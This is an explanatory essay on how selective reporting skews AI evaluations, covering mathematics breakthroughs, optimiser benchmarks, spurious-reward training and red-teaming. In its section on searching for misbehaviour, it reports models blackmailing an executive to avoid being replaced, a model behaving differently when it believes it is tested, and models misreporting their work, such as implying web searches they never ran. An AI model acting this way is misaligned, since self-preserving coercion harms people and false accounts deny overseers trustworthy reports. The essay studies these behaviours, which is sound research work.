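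Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, has defended the more ambitious goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao argues that such understanding would be most valuable when a model's behaviour fits several explanations, as it might if the model were scheming. The DeepMind team says it would welcome any ambitious method that demonstrably works on an important proxy task. But nobody has a good proxy for the hardest cases, so this condition may be unfair to the methods Gao has in mind. The condition may still be the only protection against believing an elegant but wrong explanation.

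Proxy tasks can mislead as well, particularly once people optimise for them. The DeepMind essay gives the example of a hypothetical lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at their task without advancing the real goal, and to change the task when that happens. Researchers who change their task should also report how their method did on the old one, because the change could otherwise hide a failure.

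Sheshadri et al. and Szablewski et al. have published their models, so developers can now test and adjust their tools on them as often as they like. If a new tool scores well on these models, its developers could ask another group to plant different behaviours in other models, using a training method the developers haven't seen. They could then run the tool on those models once, without adjusting it.

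## What does an AI evaluation show when its cases were picked for their outcome?

AI companies usually announce the open mathematical problems that their models solved, and safety researchers usually publish the scenarios in which a model misbehaved. Both groups pick examples for their outcome, so models look more capable or more dangerous than they would in a fair sample, even if every example is genuine.

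### Famous problems

AI has solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the model Claude Fable 5. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

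Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians have ranked it among their most important problems for more than a century, so nobody can suspect Anthropic of choosing it because it suited Claude. Generations of experts had failed to prove it, so a weak system would have had almost no chance. Even if Anthropic had first tried hundreds of other famous problems and not reported them, that would hardly weaken the evidence, because a weak system would have failed on all of them.

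The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still poor evidence of how often AI systems succeed. It is equally valid whether they can solve one in ten of the famous problems people give them or one in a thousand. Many more such results should follow soon at the first rate, but few at the second. A mathematician and a model also produced the proof together, and it doesn't show how far either would have got alone.

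A little-known problem gives less assurance that a solution is new, even if a database lists the problem as open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Thomas Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found existing papers that he hadn't known about when he marked the problems open. Weil deleted the post. Solutions to obscure problems can go unnoticed for decades, whereas mathematicians would have noticed an earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

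### Successes without failures

Most evidence about AI's mathematical ability doesn't come from controlled experiments. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) complains of severe reporting bias, in which "successes are announced and failures are not". Announcements also often omit the number of attempts, the amount of computing, the amount of human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", and add that nobody has systematically compared different models on the same problems.

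In October 2026 OpenAI did report how many problems it had tried. It gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems and released 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 results, a rate of about 9%. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted only 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. A complete Lean certificate came with 42% of the results, or about 4% of the problems. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, too few to change these rates much.

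Leech and colleagues also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The later rate could easily be lower because OpenAI used a different list of problems or a different definition of a solution, and the model probably didn't get worse. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how OpenAI drew up each list. OpenAI published its prompts, and a summary of what the model had tried, for only ten of the 372 results.

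Counting published papers gives an even higher rate. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used a language model to go through 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. They found 717 records of named open problems in papers whose authors disclosed substantial mathematical help from AI, and in 71% of these records the authors described the problem as fully resolved. This rate covers only problems that someone wrote up, and mathematicians who get nowhere with an AI system seldom write a paper about it.

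### Four ways to draw up a list

A few studies have reported their results on a whole list of problems, so we can see how much the choice of list matters. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) compiled their list from conjectures in recent mathematics papers. They used language models to remove those that weren't really open, then randomly picked 200 papers and a random conjecture from each. OpenAI's models had up to three tries at each conjecture. The other three lists are the 700 Erdős problems that Google's Aletheia attempted, the second batch of First Proof questions, and the 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark.

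| Study | Problems | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | All 700 Erdős problems marked open in December 2025 | 13 answered as Erdős intended, 8 of them already solved in the literature | Human experts |
| *First Proof Second Batch* | Ten that mathematicians had solved but not published | 7 passed for at least one of four systems | Human referees |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 conjectures picked for interest and difficulty from 652 open Erdős problems | 2 resolved by the best model within budget, 5 across all its attempts | Lean |
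| Jenne and colleagues | 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers | 125 candidate solutions, about 105 of which passed a check | A second copy of the same model |

The rates run from 2% to 70%, and newer models don't always score higher. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of Bloom's list in 2026, a few months after a group of older systems had between them given passing answers to 70% of the First Proof questions. Differences between the questions explain most of this. Every First Proof question had a human proof of at most eight pages, so the organisers knew it could be solved with existing methods. Bloom looked for conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and nobody knows whether any of those still open has a short proof. The conjectures in the random sample were mostly a few months old, and some may have had no serious attention from anyone except their authors.

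The 70% is also a total over four entrants, and Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, warn against reading seven out of ten as the score of any one. The best of the four was ProofCouncil, a program that calls several commercial models and has them check one another's work. Its developers, in *ProofCouncil* (2026), count six passes out of ten for the program, and four out of the nine problems they analysed for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro. First Proof's later comparison implies one more pass for each.

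A problem that is known to be solvable can also test less than it seems to. For the second batch, each contributor wrote a statement in advance about what was new in the human proof and how hard the problem was. The geometer Richard Schwartz supplied a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands that he had recently solved after about four years of intermittent work. He predicted that an AI system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his published paper was relevant and adapt its argument. Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by adapting his paper, and two of them reused his labels without citing him. Because Schwartz wrote his statement before the test, readers can tell that these systems succeeded at adapting a known argument. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry that had no such argument to adapt.

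### One try or many

Adamczewski and Bloom separated their benchmark from their less systematic attempts, which shows that an honest report can contain two different success rates. In the benchmark, each model had one try at each conjecture, with a limit of 72 hours and $300. Only GPT-6 Astra resolved any. When the researchers gave it more tries, some with larger budgets, it resolved three more. One of these was a 1931 conjecture about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem.

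The benchmark run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Someone planning to use Astra on a similar problem would learn more from the result of two out of 68 than from a press release truthfully saying that Astra had settled five important Erdős problems, including one of the oldest, because the two-out-of-68 result has a known cost and a fixed number of tries.

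Repeated attempts also help to separate luck from ability. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and two others in only one of three attempts each. Of the 63 conjectures it never resolved, it tried 56 between two and five times and failed all 172 attempts. Most of the conjectures were therefore either well within Astra's ability or well beyond it. The 3% depends much more on which conjectures Bloom picked than on luck during the run.

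Bloom requires a Lean proof, which probably lowers the score. A model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, often because Lean's library lacks a standard result the argument needs. But the requirement also means that nobody has to trust the judge. Formal checking still leaves some doubt about what to count. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier study that ran a proof-search program on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean. It proved or disproved nine statements from seven problems, and only four of those problems were clearly settled.

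### What the random sample adds

Jenne and colleagues' models proposed proofs of 55 of the 200 randomly sampled conjectures and counterexamples to another 70, or 62.5% of the sample. Random sampling kept the researchers from choosing problems that would make the models look good, and with 200 conjectures, chance should shift the rate by no more than about seven percentage points either way. The first pass alone produced 82 of these 125 proposed solutions, at a median cost of about a dollar per conjecture.

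The judging is a much larger source of doubt. A second copy of the same model passed 84% of the proposed solutions, and no expert checked them. In the Erdős study, experts graded 200 answers that Aletheia's checking step had approved, and only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős meant. If the approvals in the random sample were no more reliable than that, about seven of the 105 would be correct, and the success rate would fall from 53% to 3% or 4%. The newer models are probably far better at checking solutions. A few weeks of expert refereeing could narrow the range between these two figures, which random sampling can't do.

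Many of the counterexamples were also less interesting than one would expect from the phrase "disproved an open conjecture". Of those from the first two passes that survived review, a model classified about 60% as "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would have had them on a standard list of things to try. One was a graph with a single vertex, and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. Whoever posed those conjectures had probably forgotten to exclude such cases. The third pass used a stronger model on the remaining conjectures, and its counterexamples took more work to find.

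These trivial disproofs may explain why the random sample contains more counterexamples than proofs, while in the papers that Jin and colleagues examined, proofs outnumbered disproofs by 329 to 181. A mathematician who learns that a colleague's conjecture fails for a graph with one vertex is more likely to send an email than to write a paper. If so, selective publication leaves out some of AI's easy successes as well as its failures.

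### Screening problems against models

Test makers often try candidate questions on current models and drop those the models can answer. First Proof's organisers did some of this. For the first batch, they tried about twenty questions on models from Google and OpenAI before choosing ten, to find the "boundary" of what the models could do (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). For the second batch, contributors gave their problems to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two candidates because a model had pointed to published results that more or less gave the answer. None of the screening models solved any of the final ten.

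In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, who helped to prepare the second batch, describes a check of about twenty questions to see whether any were "broken", or solvable by a frontier model. Such a check makes sense because a question that a model can answer by finding the right paper tests its ability to search, and a question that every model gets right can't distinguish between models.

Screening lowers the score of any model like those used to screen. Suppose that half the candidate questions are easy for a model, which solves them 90% of the time, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The model would solve 50% of all the candidates. If the organisers now try the model once on each question and keep only its failures, nine-tenths of the questions they keep will be hard ones. On a second attempt the same model will solve

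0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of them. It doesn't score zero, because it failed some of the questions the first time through bad luck. Test makers who report that the old model solved none of their questions are therefore reporting a fact about how they chose the questions.

Screening can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a later model solves 99% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones. On all the candidate questions, it would score about 70%, or 20 points better than the old model. On the screened questions, it would score 46%, or 28 points better than the old model's second attempt. Compared with the old model's guaranteed zero, it would seem to have improved by 46 points.

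Models that weren't used in the screening have an advantage if their strengths differ from those of the models that were. First Proof's organisers couldn't screen with GPT-5.5 Pro, because OpenAI didn't offer it on terms that prevented the company from keeping the questions. GPT-5.5 Pro was the main model in three of the four systems tested. The fourth, Princeton's Momus, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed every question during screening. Momus did badly on several problems, but technical faults also disrupted its run, so nobody can tell how much the screening contributed. GPT-5.5 Pro's advantage was probably modest, since the organisers had screened with the less powerful GPT-5.5.

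A list of open problems is screened too, even if its maker never tries a model on it, because solved problems drop off. By August 2026 AI had solved several well-known Erdős problems, including the one about unit distances, so Bloom couldn't put them on his list. His benchmark measures how well a model does on problems that earlier models and several generations of mathematicians had left unsolved. As AI solves more of them, the list gets harder, and a better model may score no higher than its predecessor did a year earlier.

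### The third batch

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems in October 2026. It allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages, up from eight, and again gave each system one attempt at each problem. ProofCouncil, by then built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. First Proof (2026) reports that every problem was solved by at least one system, setting aside faults in citation and exposition. The single-query Astra run cost $36 for the whole batch, compared with $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

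Both systems solved two more problems than in the second batch, by First Proof's count. The improvement is probably real, since both were using a much stronger model, but ten problems are too few to measure it precisely. A system that solves 70% of such problems in the long run would solve at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time. The two batches also contained different problems with different limits on length, and Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling them.

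The third batch introduced negative marks for wrong answers, which gave systems a reason to decline problems they couldn't solve. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's entry, Siege, answered five problems, and the referees judged three correct. Humanize, which ran on an open-weight model, got none right. Siege therefore solved 30% of the problems set and 60% of those it answered. The first figure matters more to someone who wants a problem solved. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer will care more about the second, provided that the system chose which problems to decline before anyone graded its answers.

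### Searching for misbehaviour

Safety researchers have the opposite aim from a company announcing a proof, but they can also pick cases for their outcome. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which researchers gave language models control of a fictional company's email account. In one scenario, a model read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

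The researchers said they had built the scenario to leave the model few other ways of protecting itself or its goal. Because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original set-up, the researchers also wrote a version that those models could follow, in which o3 resorted to blackmail 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. Anthropic added that, at the time, it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

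In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. They think the AI researchers are repeating three of the ape researchers' mistakes: reading human motives into another kind of agent, relying on striking anecdotes, and working without a clear theory of what they are looking for. In one famous anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Admirers thought she had invented a name for it. Sceptics replied that she might have been signing separately for the water and the bird. A count of all the pairs of signs she made, including the meaningless ones, would have helped settle this.

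Defenders of the blackmail study can reply that one case is enough to show that something is possible. If someone claims that a model's training prevents it from ever threatening a user, a single threat refutes the claim, however long the researchers searched for it. Engineers likewise accept crash tests even though few drivers hit a concrete wall. This reply is right about what is possible, and the blackmail study supports it better than an anecdote would. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a researcher who samples enough replies can get almost any sentence once. That kind of chance can't explain a blackmail rate of 96%, even in a scenario the researchers had searched for.

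The criticism has more force when it concerns exactly what the study showed to be possible. The study shows that a model can write a blackmail message when a story leads it there. It is a further claim that the model would do so in a situation it believed was real. The researchers examined this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in under 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction. But the researchers didn't control what the model believed, and it may also have been playing along when it said the situation was real.

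### From "can happen" to "how often"

The blackmail rate is a rate within one scenario. To find how often a model misbehaves in use, a researcher would have to add up over all the situations it meets:

overall rate = sum over situations of P(situation) × P(misbehaviour in that situation).

The study estimated how often a model resorts to blackmail in a situation chosen because that rate was high. It did not estimate how often the situation arises. If one conversation in ten million resembled the scenario, a model that resorted to blackmail in 96% of those conversations would do so about once in ten million conversations overall. A service that handled a billion conversations a day would then produce about 96 threats daily. A case found by searching for a bad outcome can therefore matter a great deal even when it is rare, but researchers still need to estimate how rare it is.

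OpenAI has tried to measure the overall rate of deception in real use. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported results from a large set of conversations chosen to represent ordinary ChatGPT traffic. It judged 4.8% of replies from its older model o3 to be deceptive, and 2.1% of those from GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Deception here included everyday faults such as claiming to have finished a task that the model hadn't done. These rates are far lower than the 96% in the blackmail study, but they concern a different and usually much milder kind of behaviour, so they neither confirm nor contradict that study.

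In December 2025 OpenAI described production evaluations, a way to make such measurements before a model's release. Researchers take past conversations from users who allow this, strip out identifying details and remove the old model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and an automated grader checks it for misbehaviour. Because the conversations are real, they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. By the time Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, models recognising invented scenarios as tests had become a serious problem. The sample can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for information.

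Sampling can also miss behaviours that are rare or that arise only when people use a model in new ways. If researchers check n conversations and find no case of some behaviour, they can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n. Finding no cases in 100,000 conversations would be compatible with a rate of one in 40,000, and ruling out a rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million conversations. When a behaviour is this rare, a grader that makes even a few mistakes will produce many more false alarms than real cases. Past conversations also show only how people used the previous model. If a new model is the first that companies trust to run their email accounts, old conversations will contain few situations like the one in the blackmail study.

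Searching works best before sampling, because a search identifies what to look for and a sample can then measure how common it is. Red teams, whose job is to provoke misbehaviour, could make their results more informative by reporting how many scenarios they tried, just as Tao wants mathematicians to hear about failed proofs. Finding blackmail in the third scenario tried suggests a much more widespread tendency than finding it only after three thousand.

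A published scenario is also a poor measure of whether later models have improved, for the same reason that screened mathematics questions are. Suppose an old model and a new one each misbehave in ten of the same thousand scenarios, with each model's ten chosen at random. A red team that searches with the old model will keep the ten scenarios where it failed. The new model will probably pass all ten and appear to have improved, even though it misbehaves just as often. To compare the two models fairly, the red team would have to search for the new model's failures with the same effort, or run both models on scenarios picked without trying either.

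## Which claimed improvements in training hold up when others choose the test?

Researchers who invent a new way to train neural networks usually choose the model, its size, the training data and the older method to beat. They also tune the older method's settings, often less carefully than their own method's, and almost any new method looks good when the older one is badly tuned.

Optimisers are the best-documented case. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights after each batch of training examples to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. For years most developers of language models used AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten newer optimisers with the speedup over AdamW that researchers have claimed for each. Eight of the claimed speedups are twofold, one is 1.4-fold and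 one is threefold. Companies spend so much on training that an optimiser that really halved the work should have spread quickly, yet Wen and colleagues name only one notable model whose developers had switched, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

### Tuning the old method properly

Wen and colleagues define a speedup as

speedup = (data AdamW needs to reach a given loss) / (data the new optimiser needs to reach it).

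Poor tuning of AdamW makes a new optimiser's speedup look larger. Several of the papers had borrowed AdamW's settings from OpenAI's recipe for GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed just one of these settings, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), AdamW trained a model of 100 million parameters about twice as fast. An optimiser no better than AdamW could therefore have matched the usual claimed speedup because its inventor had tuned it but not AdamW.

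Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, in the same way. They took each setting in turn, tried a range of values while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. Copying one optimiser's settings to another would have been unfair, because Lion, for example, works best when it pulls the weights towards zero about six times as strongly as AdamW does. For their largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best settings from those of the smaller models. They checked one prediction against a full search, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

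No optimiser beat the retuned AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4, and the advantage shrank as models grew, from 1.4 at about 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the advantage no longer led to better answers. On ten standard tests, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% and those trained with Muon, one of the strongest new optimisers, averaged 66.98%.

The amount of training data also affected the ranking. The standard amount is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Muon was the best optimiser with up to four times that amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Inventors can therefore affect which optimiser wins by choosing how long to train, without changing any optimiser's settings.

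The Soap paper tuned AdamW separately and claimed a speedup of 1.4 times. Of the published claims, Wen and colleagues found this one closest to their own measurements. But tuning the baseline isn't always enough. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but with code that didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. With shuffled data, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models below half a billion parameters.

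Neutral testers can also disagree. In a comparison published at about the same time, Semenov and colleagues found that two other optimisers, Mars and AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains most of the difference between the two teams' results. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's used at least 400,000, partly because the teams had different hardware. Neither team had an optimiser to promote, but they had to choose test conditions, and their choices suited different methods.

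### Eight tasks set by a committee

AlgoPerf is a competition that takes most of these choices away from inventors. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the competition, describes a "cycle of hype and abandonment" that the organisers hoped to end. They chose eight training tasks, including image recognition, speech transcription and text translation, and set a target score and a time limit for each. All entries ran on the same hardware and scored better the faster they reached the targets.

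Entrants supplied a training algorithm and one range of settings for all eight tasks. For each task, the organisers drew five combinations of settings from that range, kept the fastest, and repeated the procedure five times to reduce the effect of luck. Everyone therefore had the same tuning budget. A second division allowed no outside tuning.

In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report 18 submissions from ten teams. Distributed Shampoo won the first division by training about 28% faster than the organisers' baseline on average. Schedule Free AdamW won the second with a gain of about 8% and was the only entry there to beat the baseline. These speedups are substantial but well short of a factor of two.

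Results varied enough between tasks that selective reporting could have supported very different claims. Distributed Shampoo, the overall winner, was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest. A competitor who reported only translation could have made it look very slow. Averages could also mislead. One entry ranked third for average speedup although it had a valid score on only four tasks, because the calculation treated each failure as if the entry had reached the target just as time ran out.

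The choice of tasks mattered less to the overall ranking. Kasimbeg and colleagues removed each task in turn, and the winner stayed the same in all but one case. The organisers also tested entries on altered versions of some tasks, created after entrants could no longer change their algorithms. Failing an altered task cancelled an entry's score on the original. Ignoring the altered tasks would have swapped two entries in the ranking and changed little else, so Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend dropping them to save money. They acknowledge that the altered tasks may have deterred entrants from tailoring their algorithms to the eight known tasks, in which case entrants might do so more without them.

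None of AlgoPerf's eight tasks involved training a language model to predict the next word, which most of the disputed optimisers were designed for. It is therefore better evidence about training algorithms in general than about the claims that Wen and colleagues tested.

### A record that others want to break

The programmer Keller Jordan took a different approach with the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. According to a copy of the contest's documentation on Trendshift, the contest grew out of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the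 time to 1.43 minutes.

Jordan thinks such a record is better evidence than a comparison run by an optimiser's inventor, and varunneal quotes him as saying "I only trust speedruns." The baseline is the previous record, which other people have already tuned as well as they can. If they tuned it badly, a competitor can expose the mistake by restoring the old method and setting a new record. In October 2024 Jordan replaced AdamW with Muon, his own optimiser, and trained the model 1.35 times as fast. Muon takes slightly longer per step, so anybody who could make AdamW learn as much per step would have beaten him. The next twelve records, by seven researchers, all kept Muon.

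Later evidence supports Jordan on the baseline. His contest model had 124 million parameters, and Wen and colleagues, who had no stake in Muon, found a speedup of 1.3 to 1.4 for the leading optimisers at about that size. They measured the speedup in data rather than time, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but his contest gave a much better estimate than the papers that claimed a factor of two.

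His argument weakens as the contest goes on, because competitors tune everything else around the optimiser in the current record. After twelve records, AdamW would have to win in a program that others had tuned for Muon. The records also leave out failed experiments. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, the entrant djdumpling (2026) mentions dozens of them before a change that saved 0.6 seconds.

METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported from existing papers or software account for a speedup of 6.7 times, adapted techniques for 3.0 and new inventions for 1.6. Since these factors multiply, most of the 31-fold improvement came from updating an old training program with existing techniques. Muon is METR's best example of an invention that spread widely, but readers know about this record because it succeeded elsewhere, so it may be a poor basis for judging the speedrun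 as a whole.

### Muon at larger scale

The weights in one layer of a network form a grid, and so does the change an optimiser proposes for them. A few patterns tend to dominate that change. The optimiser Muon rescales the change so that all its patterns have roughly equal strength, on the theory that the weak ones matter for learning too.

The speedrun established that Muon helped a small model. Jordan and other developers of Muon then used it to train a model of 1.5 billion parameters to the level of the largest GPT-2 in 10 hours, compared with 13.3 hours for AdamW. This added evidence from a model twelve times as large, but the developers again ran the comparison themselves.

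Moonshot's researchers next claimed that Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW. They had reason to find out whether Muon worked, because they hadn't invented it and planned to spend their own money on it, but their comparison may still have been unfair. Wen and colleagues point out that Moonshot tested Muon with only the standard amount of data, and the blogger calwoo, in notes titled *Muon*, attributes the factor of two to a poorly tuned AdamW.

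According to METR, the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used Muon. Their use of it shows that Muon can train a leading model without breaking down, which no small contest could have established. It is much weaker evidence of how much time Muon saved, because a company can hardly afford to train such a model again with AdamW just to compare.

Wen and colleagues doubt that Muon saved much compute. They fitted curves to 16 training runs and predicted that by 7 billion parameters Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. METR later suggested that Muon might instead be one of the innovations that help more as models grow. That looks doubtful, because the gain shrank as models grew within the range that Wen and colleagues measured. But their prediction is for a model much larger than any they tested, and companies that train far larger models than theirs have kept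 choosing Muon. At 7 billion parameters, a small saving seems more likely than either a twofold saving or a loss.

Muon's success is also weak evidence for the theory behind it, because competitors could verify that it was faster without learning why. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) report in *Muon is Not That Special* that optimisers work just as well if they give the patterns random strengths, or make the strong ones weak and the weak ones strong.

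### Rewards that carried no information

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, much of the field had adopted a target that made methods look better than they were. A model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. Researchers looking for rewards that were easier to produce often tried them by training Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open models from Alibaba, and testing the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

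Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter version with rewards that ought to have taught it little or nothing.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

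When Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with random rewards, it made almost three-quarters of the gain it made with correct ones. On models from two other families, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, random and wrong rewards usually made little difference or lowered the score. The researchers then retested two published methods that use very little feedback, one of which trains on a single example. Both methods worked on Qwen models but often failed on the other two families.

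Rewarding Qwen at random can raise its score on this test by 20 points. A gain of that size had looked like good evidence for a new kind of reward, but its likelihood ratio is close to 1. No team had to search for a model that suited its method, because Qwen was already the conventional choice. Researchers who want to keep using Qwen can include a random reward as a control, like a placebo in a medical trial, and count only the gain beyond it.

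The starting score was also too low, much as AdamW's had been. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for understating what models could do before training. They argue that training should at least beat a better prompt.

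### Memory or habit

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%. A Llama model reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On problems from a test released in 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced none and answered 2% correctly.

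Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, each a chain of five or ten calculations with random numbers. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily and random ones gave no reliable gain. When they rewarded worse answers over better ones, its performance collapsed. They conclude that memory of the test explains the earlier gains, not Qwen's general strength at mathematics. But the new problems were also pure arithmetic, unlike MATH-500, and the rewards gave partial credit for close answers instead of all or nothing. The experiment shows that random rewards don't help Qwen with everything, which is slightly less than Wu and colleagues claim.

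Shao and colleagues had instead attributed the improvement to Qwen's habit of working through problems by writing computer programs that it can't run. Answers containing a program were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers containing a program from 65% to more than 90%.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit because the training algorithm has a safety limit that stops a single update from changing a word's probability by more than about a fifth. Inside the limits, random pushes up and down cancel out on average. Above the upper limit only downward pushes count, and below the lower limit only upward ones. A word that starts with a probability of 0.85, for example, has an upper limit of 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02. No probability can reach that, so the net push on the word is never downward. Words that the model already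 favours therefore become more likely, even though the rewards are random. Shao and colleagues analysed this effect in 2025 and made it their main explanation when they revised the paper in 2026.

The two accounts are compatible, and Wu and colleagues use the same mechanism in theirs. The limit explains why training strengthens what a model already tends to do, and memorised answers would explain why those tendencies so often led to the right answer on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a school maths competition, fit this explanation. Random and wrong rewards raised Qwen's score by about ten points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, written after the model was trained, every reward except the one based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

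Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about what caused Qwen's gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internal layers and traces the gains to memorised answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026), Chen and colleagues reply that random rewards can help even without contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. A survey, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), calls the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and limits. On any of these accounts, much of the gain on MATH-500 reflects what Qwen had learned before it was trained with a new reward.

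### Improvements found by AI agents

AI agents can now run thousands of training experiments against a fixed score, which makes it easier to select changes and to count how many were tried. In March 2026 Karpathy left an agent to improve the training of a small language model for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. If every change were useless but had a 5% chance of looking helpful, about 35 would have looked helpful by luck. But Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. Luck in the first test could not have helped in the second, so at least some of the changes were real improvements.

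Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports no test of its agents' winning recipe outside the speedrun contest. Two agents made about 10,000 runs on a version of the speedrun in which entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings. The best agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The agents mostly combined and tuned already published ideas, and they failed to improve on the baseline when Prime Intellect required new ones. They also rarely removed anything, and the team cut about 20 more steps by deleting harmful parts of the recipe. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) acknowledges that its own agents' ideas also lack outside tests and may not work on larger models or other data.

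Some improvements found by agents fail on other tasks. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned an image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and then worked on a larger network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Removing blends of two pictures from the training gained 0.68 percentage points on the first task, but adding them back gained 0.77 on the second. The agent carried over its old settings without comment until a person told it to check them.

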